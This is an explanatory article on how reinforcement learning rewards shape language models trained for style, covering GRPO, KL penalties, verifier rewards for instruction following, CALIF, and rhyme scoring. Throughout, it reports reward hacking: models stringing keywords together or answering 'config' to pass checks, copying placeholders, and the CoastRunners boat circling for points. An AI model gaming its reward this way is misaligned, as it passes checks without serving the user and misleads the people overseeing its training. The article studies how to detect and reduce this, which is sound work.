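# Rewarding Style and Wordplay in Reinforcement Learning, and How Proxy Rewards Shape What Models Learn

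## How a reward trains a language model, and why style needs a stand-in measure

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that it takes a growing share of the computing power that goes into such models. In mathematics or programming, a program can easily produce the score by comparing an answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Tone, wit, rhyme and an author's manner can't be scored this way, so a developer who wants them has to pick something countable or scorable to stand in for them. Training then raises that quantity,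 regardless of how else the text changes.

### Policy, rollout, reward and advantage

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and it answers by drawing one of them at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a response it produces for scoring during training is called a rollout, and the number the scoring rule gives that response is called the reward. Training shifts probability from some responses to others rather than editing the responses themselves.

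A reward of 6 means little until one knows what the same prompt usually earns. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, settles this by comparison. The policy produces a group of rollouts for one prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline:

advantage of a rollout = its reward − the mean reward of its group

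Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO needs no such network, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the saved memory as one of its benefits. *DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64 rollouts per question, Baldo and colleagues use 16 in their experiments, and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of training on mathematics and code, uses 8.

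Suppose a developer wants replies to sound cheerful and gives each reply one point per exclamation mark. A user writes that her sister has passed her driving test, and the policy produces four rollouts.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What lovely news. She must be thrilled, and you must be proud of her. | 0 | −2 |
| Congratulations to her! All that practice paid off. | 1 | −1 |
| Good for her! Where will she drive first? | 1 | −1 |
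| Wow!!! Yay!!! Driving test. | 6 | +4 |

The mean is 2. Training makes only one reply more likely, the one most readers would rank last, and it pushes the warmest reply down the most. Every token in a rollout shares the rollout's advantage, so this update reinforces "Driving test." as much as the exclamation marks. Over thousands of groups, the effects on incidental words tend to cancel out, while the exclamation marks appear in the winning rollouts every time.

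The comparison also sets no upper limit on the number of marks. Once the policy has shifted, the replies in a later group might have 3, 6, 6 and 9 marks. The mean is now 6, so a reply with six marks has an advantage of zero, and only the reply with nine has a positive advantage. If all four replies have the same number of marks, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which matters a good deal for behaviours that the model almost never shows at first.

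*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the first group above, the standard deviation is about 2.35, so the advantages become −0.85, −0.43, −0.43 and +1.71. In a group with 0, 0, 0 and 1 marks, the rollout with one mark gets an advantage of +1.73 after division, so it is reinforced about as strongly as the rollout with six marks in the first group. Baldo and colleagues leave the division out. Both *DeepSeekMath* and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* also clip the update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio from its value when the policy produced the rollouts, moving it further in the same direction earns no more credit.

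### The goal, the proxy and the learned behaviour

The driving-test example involves a goal, a proxy reward and a learned behaviour, which are easy to confuse. The goal is for a reader to find the reply cheerful. The proxy reward, a computable reward that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly, is the number of exclamation marks. The learned behaviour is whatever the policy does after training, which here is to overuse exclamation marks.

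Training needs a proxy because it uses too many rollouts for people to score them all. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained on two million rollouts per task but collected at most about 60,000 human judgements for any task. People also disagree. When labellers in that study picked the happiest of four continuations, two of them chose the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even the researchers agreed with one another only 62% of the time.

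Training therefore runs on proxies, and a proxy usually starts out as a fair guide. In ordinary writing, for example, exclamation marks do go with good cheer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes what usually happens when a model is optimised against a proxy. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Optimisation then leads the policy to produce kinds of text that were rare when someone chose or fitted the measure, and for that text the proxy becomes a poor guide to quality. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its worth once people make it a target. The survey calls the difference between a response's true value and its proxy reward the proxy gap, and finds that models most often exploit it through surface features such as length, politeness and formatting. Style is a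 difficult case because surface features are part of the goal. A cheerful letter may well contain an exclamation mark or two, so the first stretch of training on the number of exclamation marks would look like success.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without serving the goal behind it, or while harming that goal. It can happen without any intent on the model's part, because the training update makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a much-cited case in which a program learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game where players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored on average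 20% more than human players. Cases in language models can be less dramatic. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model to write short stories, with predicted human preference as the reward, almost all of its stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to optimise. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe in this sense, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy and lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only attic cleaning is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores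 higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. The paper also shows that if a policy can assign any probabilities to actions, every pair of measures is hackable unless both rank all policies the same way or one gives every policy the same score.

This is a worst-case result, and Skalse and colleagues say that their definitions are conservative. It shows that a harmful improvement in the proxy reward exists, but not whether a given training run would reach it. A run that rewards exclamation marks plainly would. For subtler proxies, the answer depends on how far training moves the policy, which developers can limit directly.

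### The KL penalty

Before reinforcement learning starts, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the policy has moved from it. To compute it, one draws responses from the policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference model would seldom produce. Training with a KL penalty maximises

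average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the price of moving away. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from each rollout's reward. GRPO puts it into the training loss as a separate term.

This objective has an exact solution. At the optimum no shift of a little probability from one response to another can bring a gain, and that requires the quantity r − β log(P / P_ref) to be the same for every response. Solving for P gives

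P(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r its reward, P_ref its probability under the reference model, and Z(x) the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating beliefs, with the reference model as the starting point and the reward as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

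What β does is easiest to see with numbers. Let the reference model answer the driving-test message with no exclamation mark 70% of the time, with one mark 29.9% of the time, and with six marks once in a thousand replies. Rewarding each mark with one point leads to these optima:

| | No marks | One mark | Six marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| β = 5 | 65.5% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
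| β = 1 | 36.5% | 42.4% | 21.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 98.2% |

When β is high, the policy hardly changes, and when it is low, a reply that used to be very rare becomes nearly the only one. No setting in the table yields what the developer wanted, because β controls how strongly the policy favors replies that score well on the proxy, not which replies score well. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so giving ten points per mark instead of one would have the same effect as dividing β by ten.

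The table also shows why a proxy can seem accurate when checked and still fail. A developer who checked a thousand replies from the reference model would find about one with six marks, and would conclude that the count tracks cheerfulness fairly well. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a simplified case. A judge can agree with expert opinion on nearly everything a model ordinarily writes but overrate a few rare outputs, and training on its scores can then lead the model to produce exactly those outputs.

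At β = 0 the penalty disappears, and the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With a perfect measure of cheerfulness, the model would still give everyone who sent the same prompt the same, most cheerful response. The loss of variety is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking, though the two often occur together. The formula also can't introduce a response that has zero probability under the starting model, since multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

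Real runs only approach this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate it for one of their tasks and found that their policies were well short of it after two million rollouts, though longer training closed most of the gap. A common value for β in GRPO is 0.04, which both *DeepSeekMath* and *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* used. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum at that value would multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(25), or about 72 billion. At such settings, the penalty mostly slows the policy's change during training.

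The penalty helps in some cases and not in others. In *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a larger β lowered scores on a test of mathematical problems, but in another experiment training was unstable without the penalty and stable with either of two ways of applying it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining without the penalty, and that the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. A developer may accept less variety when training a model for mathematics, but variety is often part of the goal when training for style.

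### The first experiments with style

Much of this was already visible in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the recipe to GPT-2, an early language model. They borrowed the KL term from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. The model received a 32- to 64-token excerpt from a novel and wrote the next 24 tokens. In one task the continuation was supposed to be positive and happy, and in another it was supposed to be vividly descriptive.

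They began by using a classifier, trained to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones, as a stand-in for human judgement. The reward was the logarithm of the odds that the text was positive. Without a KL penalty to keep it close to the reference model, the policy produced the same line after a love scene, a retort about a dress and a passage about an exploded aircraft: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at either end. The classifier's score for such text was about +8, or a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment. Adding a bonus for variety gave more varied gibberish with about the same score. Only the KL penalty kept the text readable. The penalty was also part of the definition of the task, because people judged the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on the subject.

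Ziegler and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a model fitted to human choices. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the best, and 5,000 choices were enough. The same pool of labellers judged the resulting policy, which the researchers called perilous because a good result shows only that training has fitted these people's choices. By majority vote of three, the labellers preferred the policy to the untuned model in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. They also preferred it to the policy trained on the review classifier in 77% of cases. Both rewards were proxies for the same goal, and the samples suggest why the classifier did worse. Given a tense scene between Ailia and Gunnar, the policy trained on the classifier wrote "I love this whole room", which reads like a line from a hotel review.

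Training on the better proxy also gave the model a new habit. The paper prints nine continuations from the sentiment policy trained on human choices, and seven of them mention a smile, compared with none of the nine from the untuned model. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and nobody had told the labellers to look for smiles.

The same study shows that human choices are themselves a proxy. The researchers collected 60,000 choices between summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, and the policies trained on them learned to copy. Whole sentences from the source made up 98% of the sentences in their news summaries and 71% in their Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. Nobody had told the labellers to penalise copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that those in a hurry had used it as a quick sign of accuracy.

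An accident in that work shows that training follows the reward as coded, even when the code is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the run had finished. They proposed that any labeller should be able to halt a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

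Developers now draw their measures of style from four main sources, all of them proxies:

- Program checks count or match something in the text, such as a forbidden word or the number of sentences.
- Learned style scores come from a model trained to recognise one quality, as the review classifier recognised positive sentiment.
- Preference models predict which of two responses people would choose.
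- Judges are language models that score or compare responses, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric.

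## Rewarding words, length and format with rules a program can check

Program checks are the cheapest of these four sources, costing almost nothing to run. They suit conditions such as a word limit, a required keyword, a banned punctuation mark or a list with an unusual separator. A verifier is a program that checks whether a response meets such a condition, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result as the reward. The same response always gets the same result. However, the verifier checks only the condition, not whether the response answers the request that came with it.

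### From an instruction to a verifier

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, print a prompt with the instruction "the word interview should appear at least 5 times". A verifier for it takes a few lines of pseudocode:

```
verifier at_least(response, keyword, n):
    text  = response in lower case
    words = text, split at everything that is not a letter
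    count = number of entries in words that equal keyword
    if count >= n: return 1
    otherwise:     return 0
```

For this instruction, the call is at_least(response, "interview", 5). The keyword and the number are variables, so one template can produce thousands of instructions.

Even a program this short requires choices that the instruction leaves open. The version above counts "Interview" and the first part of "interview-based", but not "interviews" or "interviewer". A version that matched the letters anywhere in the text would count all four. A user might accept either reading, but training rewards only what the code counts, so under the stricter version a response with six natural uses of "interviews" gets no reward.

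A reward of either 1 or 0 avoids one problem with the exclamation-mark reward in the driving-test example, which gave another point for every extra mark. Using "interview" fifty times earns no more than using it five times, so the model has no incentive to go far past the target. But the rest of the response has no effect on the reward.

Language models count badly, so they check these rules less reliably than code does. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on pairs of responses in which the worse one broke a rule. When the rule concerned length, format or keywords, code identified the better response in 60.6% of pairs and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in 31.5%. When it concerned style or content, the figures were 13.2% for code and 48.1% for QwQ-32B. Peng and colleagues therefore used code for the first kind of rule and the reasoning model for the second, and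 averaged the two results into one reward.

### Training on many constraints

IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 25 constraint templates, has been the most popular test of this skill. By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on it, and Pyatkin and colleagues argued that most models had overfitted to its templates. They wrote 58 new constraints for a harder test, IFBench, and another 29 for training, each with its own verifier. The test constraints include using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, writing two statements for every question, and leaving out all spaces. IFBench has 300 prompts, and most of its constraints are attached to real user requests. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on it.

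Their training method, IF-RLVR, runs GRPO on ordinary requests that carry one or more constraints. The prompt about interviews, for example, also requires at least 972 words, four other keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The reward adds up the verdicts:

reward = v₁ × m₁ × w₁ + v₂ × m₂ × w₂ + … + vₙ × mₙ × wₙ

Here vᵢ is the verdict on constraint i, and the multiplier mᵢ and weight wᵢ together determine how many points the constraint is worth. If each constraint is worth one point, a response that meets three of the four scores 3.

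Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training data to see what helps the skill generalize to new instructions. Training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one. Using up to five or six improved results on both IFEval and IFBench, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

The range of numbers in the training prompts also mattered, because learning to follow a constraint in one range transferred only partly to another. In one run, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20, with similar gaps for the other constraints. That policy consistently scored lower than one trained on the test ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

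They also left out whole categories of constraint during training. IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword constraints and barely changed without letter-case or format constraints. The starting model already passed 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of the letter-case constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so the small changes may partly reflect how little room some categories had to improve, rather than transfer from other categories.

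A plain sum also favours easy constraints, because meeting an easy one adds as much reward as meeting a hard one. In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that it reliably improved performance on easy constraints but barely improved performance on some of the hardest. Their alternative gives less reward for constraints the policy already meets often. If n of the K rollouts in a group meet a constraint, the reward for meeting it is 1 − n/K. In a group of 16, that reward is 0.125 for a constraint that 14 rollouts meet and about 0.94 for one that a single rollout meets. Another term favours pairs of constraints that are rarely met together.

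Zhang and colleagues combined this reward with a short round of supervised training on successful responses to the harder constraints. One small model scored 44.3 on IFBench with the combination, up from 35.1 with the plain sum, and another scored 48.4, up from 39.5. The supervised round accounts for about four points of each gain. The researchers measured only whether responses met the constraints, not how well the responses answered the prompts.

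For their main results, Pyatkin and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B DPO, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward. IF-RLVR raised this checkpoint's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The starting scores in the paper's introduction, 82.4 and 28.9, are for the finished Tülu 3 model, a later checkpoint. On IFBench's word-level constraints, the pass rate rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Scores for school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only a point or two.

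### Passing the check without answering

The prompt about interviews is a mathematics question. A flower shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every one-yuan price cut sells another 25 pots. The task is to find the cut that brings the highest daily profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, for a profit of 10,404 yuan. The trained model's response instead repeats "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, without a price, a profit or a complete sentence. If it continues long enough, that string meets all four constraints and earns the full reward. A correct solution that used "interview" only twice would earn at most 3 points out of 4.

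Those constraints all set minimums, which a model can easily meet by padding. Maximums have the opposite effect and encourage it to write too little. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. The starting model wrote a sound explanation that already met the limit. After IF-RLVR, the model answered with the single word "config", which also meets the limit.

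Models can also satisfy format rules without doing the task. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *IFDECORATOR* that models copied placeholders from the prompt. When told to write a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, a model can return exactly `<<title>>` and pass a verifier that looks for matching brackets.

Some loss of quality is acceptable when a request includes a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues point out that a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice has to be worse as a recipe. But answers to requests without such constraints also got worse. The Tülu checkpoint's score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that training on verifiable constraints similarly produced a high IFEval score of 89.4 but worse answers on Arena-Hard, which tests response quality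 on difficult prompts.

Peng and colleagues got a different result with their mixture of code and judge. Starting from an earlier Tülu 3 checkpoint, which already passed many more IFEval prompts in 64 attempts than in one, they raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. Two differences could explain this. About 78% of their training constraints concerned style, content and other matters that only the judge checked, so a string of keywords would have missed much of the reward. Their checkpoint also had more room to improve because its answers started out poor. With a second starting model, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5. Training on constraints does not have to make answers worse, but a reward made up only of countable rules does not prevent that.

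### Adding a check on the answer

Pyatkin and colleagues' remedy was to combine the verifier with a preference model. Let V be the verifier reward and S the preference model's score for the response. The final reward F is

- V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the preference model's average score. If each constraint is worth one point, scoring above the threshold is worth 1.5 points. A well-written answer that meets one of two constraints gets a reward of 2, while a string of keywords that meets both gets 1.5. A response that fails every constraint gets zero, however well written it is. Raising S further above 7 doesn't increase the reward, which limits what the policy can gain by exploiting the preference model.

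| Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the damage to general answers, but it kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The reward may not account for the whole difference, because the combined run lasted 1,100 steps with 8 rollouts per prompt, while the standard set-up used 16 rollouts and typically ran for about 2,000 steps.

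Guo and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a response earns 1 if it passes every constraint and a judge confirms that it does what the user wanted, and 0 otherwise. To measure hacking, they wrote trap prompts designed to elicit known shortcuts, such as copied placeholders and pointless repetition. They kept the results out of the reward so that the policy could not learn to avoid detection. When scripts alone supplied the reward, the share of trap prompts that triggered a shortcut peaked at about 66%. Guo and colleagues report that adding the judge's check cut the rate from 14.53% to 7.60%, and that a KL penalty without the check did not solve the problem. They also found that a worse model can score higher on IFEval. One run without the check reached 90.0% with a high rate of shortcuts, compared with 83.73% for their full method on a seven-billion-parameter model.

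### High scores and thin answers in released models

IFBench scores have risen a great deal since 2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page lists Grok 4.3 (Medium) first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. IFBench rankings differ from rankings of general ability. In May, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) noted that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. A staff member at Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that laboratories invest less in complex instruction following than in coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of other work. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index because it no longer separated the leading models well enough.

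The high scores don't measure how well a response answers the request, so Yoon and colleagues had three language models rate this from 1 to 10 and averaged the ratings. All the leading models in the comparison answered well when they saw the request alone. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of their answers, especially for the models that met the most constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, answered one request with a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also called for exactly five numbers, the model's entire reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the verifier but was rated 2.00.

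Developers train their models in different ways, so a pattern across models can't show that verifier rewards caused the thin answers. The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues tested, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints but gave worse answers. The training also included tasks other than instruction following, so this comparison can't fully isolate the effect of rewarding constraints.

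Yoon and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and on Tülu 3 8B DPO. IF-RLVR lowered answer quality in all five configurations. Quality fell most for word-level constraints, where passes also increased most and replies became much shorter.

These runs also help separate reward hacking from the loss of quality that a constraint makes unavoidable. On prompts where the starting model had failed the check and the trained model passed it, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Part of that drop may have been unavoidable. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the starting model had already passed, as with the Python function. In those cases the starting model could already write a better answer that met the constraint, and training moved it away from that answer.

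### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the failure with Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. A good response is one that is probable given both the request and the constraints, and

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The factor p(c | y, x) is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the verifier stands in for. The factor p(y | x) is the probability of the response as an answer to the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so it does not affect which one is best. After taking logarithms, the best response is the one that maximises

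log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

IF-RLVR rewards a response only for meeting the prompt's constraints. If the constraint is to include exactly five numbers, "No. 0 1 2 3 4" earns the same reward as a full explanation with five numbers, although the explanation is a far more probable answer to the request. In the OLMo 3 comparison, the quality of the responses and their likelihood given the request alone both fell after RLVR.

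The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, but it does not fill this gap. The reference model used for the penalty sees the request and the constraints together, so the penalty does not measure how well a response fits the request alone. It also slows useful changes along with harmful ones. Yoon and colleagues raised the penalty in IF-RLVR until Qwen3-1.7B's answers were as good as before training, with a rating of 3.98. The model then met the constraints on 23.00% of prompts, compared with 22.22% at the start.

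A more direct approach is to reward the missing likelihood itself. The usual measure is an average over the tokens of the response:

ℓ(y; x) = (1 / |y|) × Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, yₜ is the token at position t, and π_ref gives its probability under the reference model. Without the average, long answers would score lower because every extra token lowers the total probability.

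However, a policy can raise the average by repeating itself. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the model gives the next repetition a probability near one, and the logarithm of that probability is close to zero. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1.5 per token, and the policy adds 900 tokens of repetition that average −0.05. The average rises to about −0.2, although the repetition is of no use to the reader.

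Yoon and colleagues found this behaviour when they added a bonus proportional to exp(ℓ) for responses that met at least one constraint. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, and the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 that IF-RLVR reached without the bonus.

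### Rewarding a range of likelihoods

Their solution, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), favours responses whose likelihood lies within a range. Before training, the reference model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The average log-likelihoods of these two answers, both computed given the request alone, set the range. The constrained answer gives the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer gives the upper bound, ℓ₁. Let r be the share of constraints that a rollout meets and ℓ its own average log-likelihood given the request. The reward is

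- r, if ℓ < ℓ₀
- r + α, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0
- 0, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r = 0
- 0, if ℓ > ℓ₁

The bonus α is 0.1 in the main experiments. Occasionally the constrained answer is the more likely of the two, so ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁ and no range exists. A rollout then earns r up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

The table shows the rewards for a prompt with two constraints, with invented bounds of −1.5 and −0.8.

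| Response | Constraints met | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list of numbers | 2 of 2 | −5.9 | 1.0 |
| Full answer | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| Full answer | 1 of 2 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Repeated phrases | 2 of 2 | −0.3 | 0 |

The bare list still earns more than a full answer that misses a constraint, so the bonus matters most when several rollouts meet the same number of constraints. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass, four with full answers and four with bare lists. Under IF-RLVR, they all have an advantage of zero. Under CALIF, the full answers earn 1.1 and the lists earn 1.0. In the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation, this gives the full answers an advantage of +1 and the lists −1, so even a small bonus can strongly affect training.

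Both bounds were necessary. When Yoon and colleagues removed the lower one, so that the bare list would also receive the bonus, Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank to 106 tokens and its quality fell to 2.16. Without the upper bound, responses lengthened to 780 tokens and quality fell to 3.51.

Averaged over the five configurations, the results were as follows.

| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
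|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF's main drawback is that it improved constraint satisfaction by only 7.66 points, compared with 17.95 for IF-RLVR (middle column). Some of the passes it missed had little value, since many of IF-RLVR's passes came from replies like "config". With CALIF, quality fell by only 0.28 points on prompts that the starting model had failed and the CALIF policy passed, and it did not fall on prompts that the starting model had already passed. In direct comparisons, a judge preferred CALIF's responses to IF-RLVR's in 78.1% of cases, counting ties as half.

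CALIF's advantage also held on three benchmarks that use written criteria for both constraints and content. CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in only four, all on measures of format. A developer whose model's output feeds another program, and who needs an exact format more than a good explanation, might therefore still prefer IF-RLVR's plain verifier.

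CALIF also produced lower-quality answers than a reward that used a judge. Yoon and colleagues tested a reward that gave the same bonus of 0.1 when a larger language model rated the answer above average. For Tülu 3, quality was 5.43 with the judge and 5.23 with CALIF. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, it was 5.32 with the judge and 4.95 with CALIF. The judge had an advantage because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. The policies trained with it also scored two to three points lower on meeting constraints. CALIF takes less compute, since it needs no judge and at most one extra pass through the reference model for each rollout.

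CALIF's formula is also limited because it treats the starting model's own answers as the standard, on the premise that the model already answers the request well. An excellent answer gets no bonus if the starting model assigns its wording a low probability, and a correct answer that is more predictable than the unconstrained one gets no reward. The missing bonus could matter most for wit or an unusual voice, where good wording is often improbable. One of the three benchmarks, FollowBench, includes constraints on style. CALIF raised the share of FollowBench instructions that models followed completely in four of the five configurations, but Yoon and colleagues do not report results for the style constraints separately.

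## Rewarding rhyme, jokes and word games

Rhymes and jokes often depend on the kind of unlikely wording that earns no bonus under CALIF, but a program can still check a rhyme directly by comparing how the two lines are pronounced. Whether a joke or a clue in a guessing game succeeds depends on someone else's reaction. The same sentence may make one listener laugh and not another, so the text alone isn't enough to determine the reaction. A developer who wants to reward the reaction has to get it from a stand-in listener during training or predict it from people's reactions to other texts.

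### Scoring a rhyme in Japanese rap

In *Constructing a Japanese Rap Lyric Generation Model with GRPO*, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Japanese model to write two bars (lines) of rap on a given theme. They avoided existing lyrics because Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has warned that generated text may infringe copyright if it resembles a protected work. Instead, the model had to learn rhyme from synthetic lines and a computed reward.

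Their reward treats two bars as rhyming when the last vowels match, even if the consonants differ, and the match can run across several words. Japanese writing does not show these vowels directly. Many kanji, the characters that Japanese took from Chinese, have several readings, and the right one depends on the context. The reward program therefore starts by recovering the sound:

1. MeCab, a program that analyses Japanese text, supplies the pronunciation of each bar.
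2. The reward program writes the pronunciation in Roman letters and deletes everything except a, i, u, e, o and N, a nasal sound that takes up a beat of its own.
3. It keeps the last five letters of each sequence.

One pair of bars in the synthetic data ends in "ga yamitsuki" and "-ra daisuki". Both endings reduce to the vowels "aaiui", so they rhyme perfectly under this measure.

For imperfect rhymes, the program computes an edit distance, the cost of the cheapest set of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one ending into the other. Replacing a vowel with a similar one, such as i with e, costs 1, while replacing a with u costs 5. Inserting or deleting a letter costs 1 at either end of the sequence and 3 in between. The program multiplies each cost by a weight that depends on the position p, counted from 0 to 4:

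weight = ((p + 1) / 5)³

The five weights are 0.008, 0.064, 0.216, 0.512 and 1, so a mismatch on the last vowel counts 125 times as much as the same mismatch on the first.

Take the endings aaiui and aaiue. They differ only in the last vowel, and replacing i with e there costs 1 × 1 = 1. The rhyme score is

rhyme = 1 − distance / maximum distance

Ogawa and Kawahara do not state the maximum cost used as the divisor, so the scores here are illustrations. Deleting all five vowels and inserting five others costs about 6.77, and a divisor of 6.77 gives the example pair a score of 0.85. Replacing all five at the highest cost would come to 5 × 1.8 = 9, since the weights add up to 1.8, and a divisor of 9 gives the pair 0.89. But because no pair needs to cost more than about 6.77, a divisor of 9 would keep every score above about 0.25, and the paper lists one at 0.224. With either divisor, a near-rhyme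 earns most of the available reward.

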